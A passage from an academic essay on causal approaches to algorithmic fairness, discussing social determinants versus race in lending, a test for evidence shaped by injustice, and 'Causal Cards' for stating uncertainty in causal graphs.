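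Under this definition, school funding per pupil in a postcode area is a social determinant, because a government can improve it. The postcode itself is not, because it is only a label, and an applicant's race is not, because it belongs to a person. For the lender, this would mean replacing the area rating with the factors behind it, such as schools, jobs and earlier refusals of credit.

Their approach avoids the question of what race consists of, since a researcher can measure school funding without answering it. It also shows a weakness in the loan graph. Dana's area rating depends on how her neighbours repaid their loans, and her repayments will affect her neighbours' ratings. Graphs of separate individuals leave out such influences.

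However, the method can miss discrimination between people from the same region. Tang and colleagues' theoretical model of college admissions assumes that, among applicants from the same region, race makes no difference to academic preparation. This assumption lets them show how policies based only on race can create new injustices, but it also excludes the possibility that a teacher treats Black and white pupils in one classroom differently. Their variables also still depend on race, because they count the racial composition of a postcode area as a social determinant, and someone has to classify the residents by race to measure it.

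### Removing the injustice instead of changing the race

In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) compare police patrols assigned using records of past crime with patrols assigned using cameras spread evenly over the city. Both methods send more officers to minority neighbourhoods, and race influences the results of both, so a criterion that looks only for an effect of race cannot explain why using crime records seems less fair. Loi and colleagues argue that camera footage would still be good evidence of a crime in a society without injustice, while records of past crime are informative largely because segregation and disinvestment have concentrated crime in certain places.

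Their test is to identify the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative, determine whether an injustice is part of that mechanism, and consider whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without the injustice. If it would not, institutions should be more cautious about using it to punish people or restrict their liberty.

They themselves apply the test to credit. A postcode predicts creditworthiness today because it reflects unequal access to wealth, and they think this connection would probably break down without residential segregation. They do not discuss income, but it seems to pass the test. Past injustice has lowered Dana's income, but people with higher incomes would find it easier to repay a loan in any society. Income resembles diabetes in their example, which may be more common in poor communities because of injustice but would make a drug less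 effective in any world. If income does pass, the lender should score on income alone. This is the same remedy as treating income as a resolving variable, and it leaves the same gap of 16 points.

Loi and colleagues claim that the test escapes Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection because it changes unjust processes and leaves race alone. This is largely right, since the test doesn't require anyone to say what Dana would be like as a white woman. They consider the reply that removing segregation would change everything else too, and answer that many mechanisms, such as the optics of a camera, do not depend on injustice. This answer works for cameras, but it is much harder to say what would remain of social evidence such as employment history, and they accept that one can have only reasonable confidence.

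The test determines whether an institution may rely on a certain kind of evidence. It does not measure anything, and it does not apply to a lender who refuses Black applicants out of dislike, without relying on evidence. It also requires agreement on which processes are unjust. But it can give a reason to use tainted evidence to help people. If postcodes predict default because of segregation, that is a reason not to refuse loans by postcode, and also a reason to offer help with deposits in postcodes with high predicted default.

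### Stating how uncertain the graph is

In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) want a claim about fairness to carry no more authority than the evidence for its causal graph allows. They leave the category in the graph and propose that each claim come with a document called a Causal Card. The card records the decision, the graph, what the analysts assumed or left out, whether the finding holds under other plausible graphs, and what the institution did as a result. It also labels the finding stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved.

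Their demonstration uses the Adult data set, a standard collection of American census records in which the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. They ran three programs that search data for causal structure:

| Program | Paths to salary |
|---|---|
| PC | From sex, both directly and through variables such as marital status and working hours |
| GES | From sex directly, but none from race |
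| FCI | From marital status only; the rest unresolved |

An auditor who had run only GES might have reported that race does not affect salary. Zanna and colleagues point out that the auditor could correctly report only that GES found no path from race to salary among these variables. The data set contains nothing about inherited wealth or discrimination by employers.

A card shows how far to trust a causal claim, but it does not give the clear verdict that a regulator or court may want. It helps most with uncertainty that better data could reduce. More data would not settle the dispute over constitution, because all three programs assume that the links they look for are causal. No amount of census data would make them report that a link between race and neighbourhood is partly a matter of definition. Zanna and colleagues do ask analysts to record disputes about a variable's role. In the loan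 example, the entry for postcode would have to cover whether it is an effect of race, a confounder, a proxy or part of race itself. Analysts disagree about this, and the share of the gap that counts against the lender depends on which role they choose.
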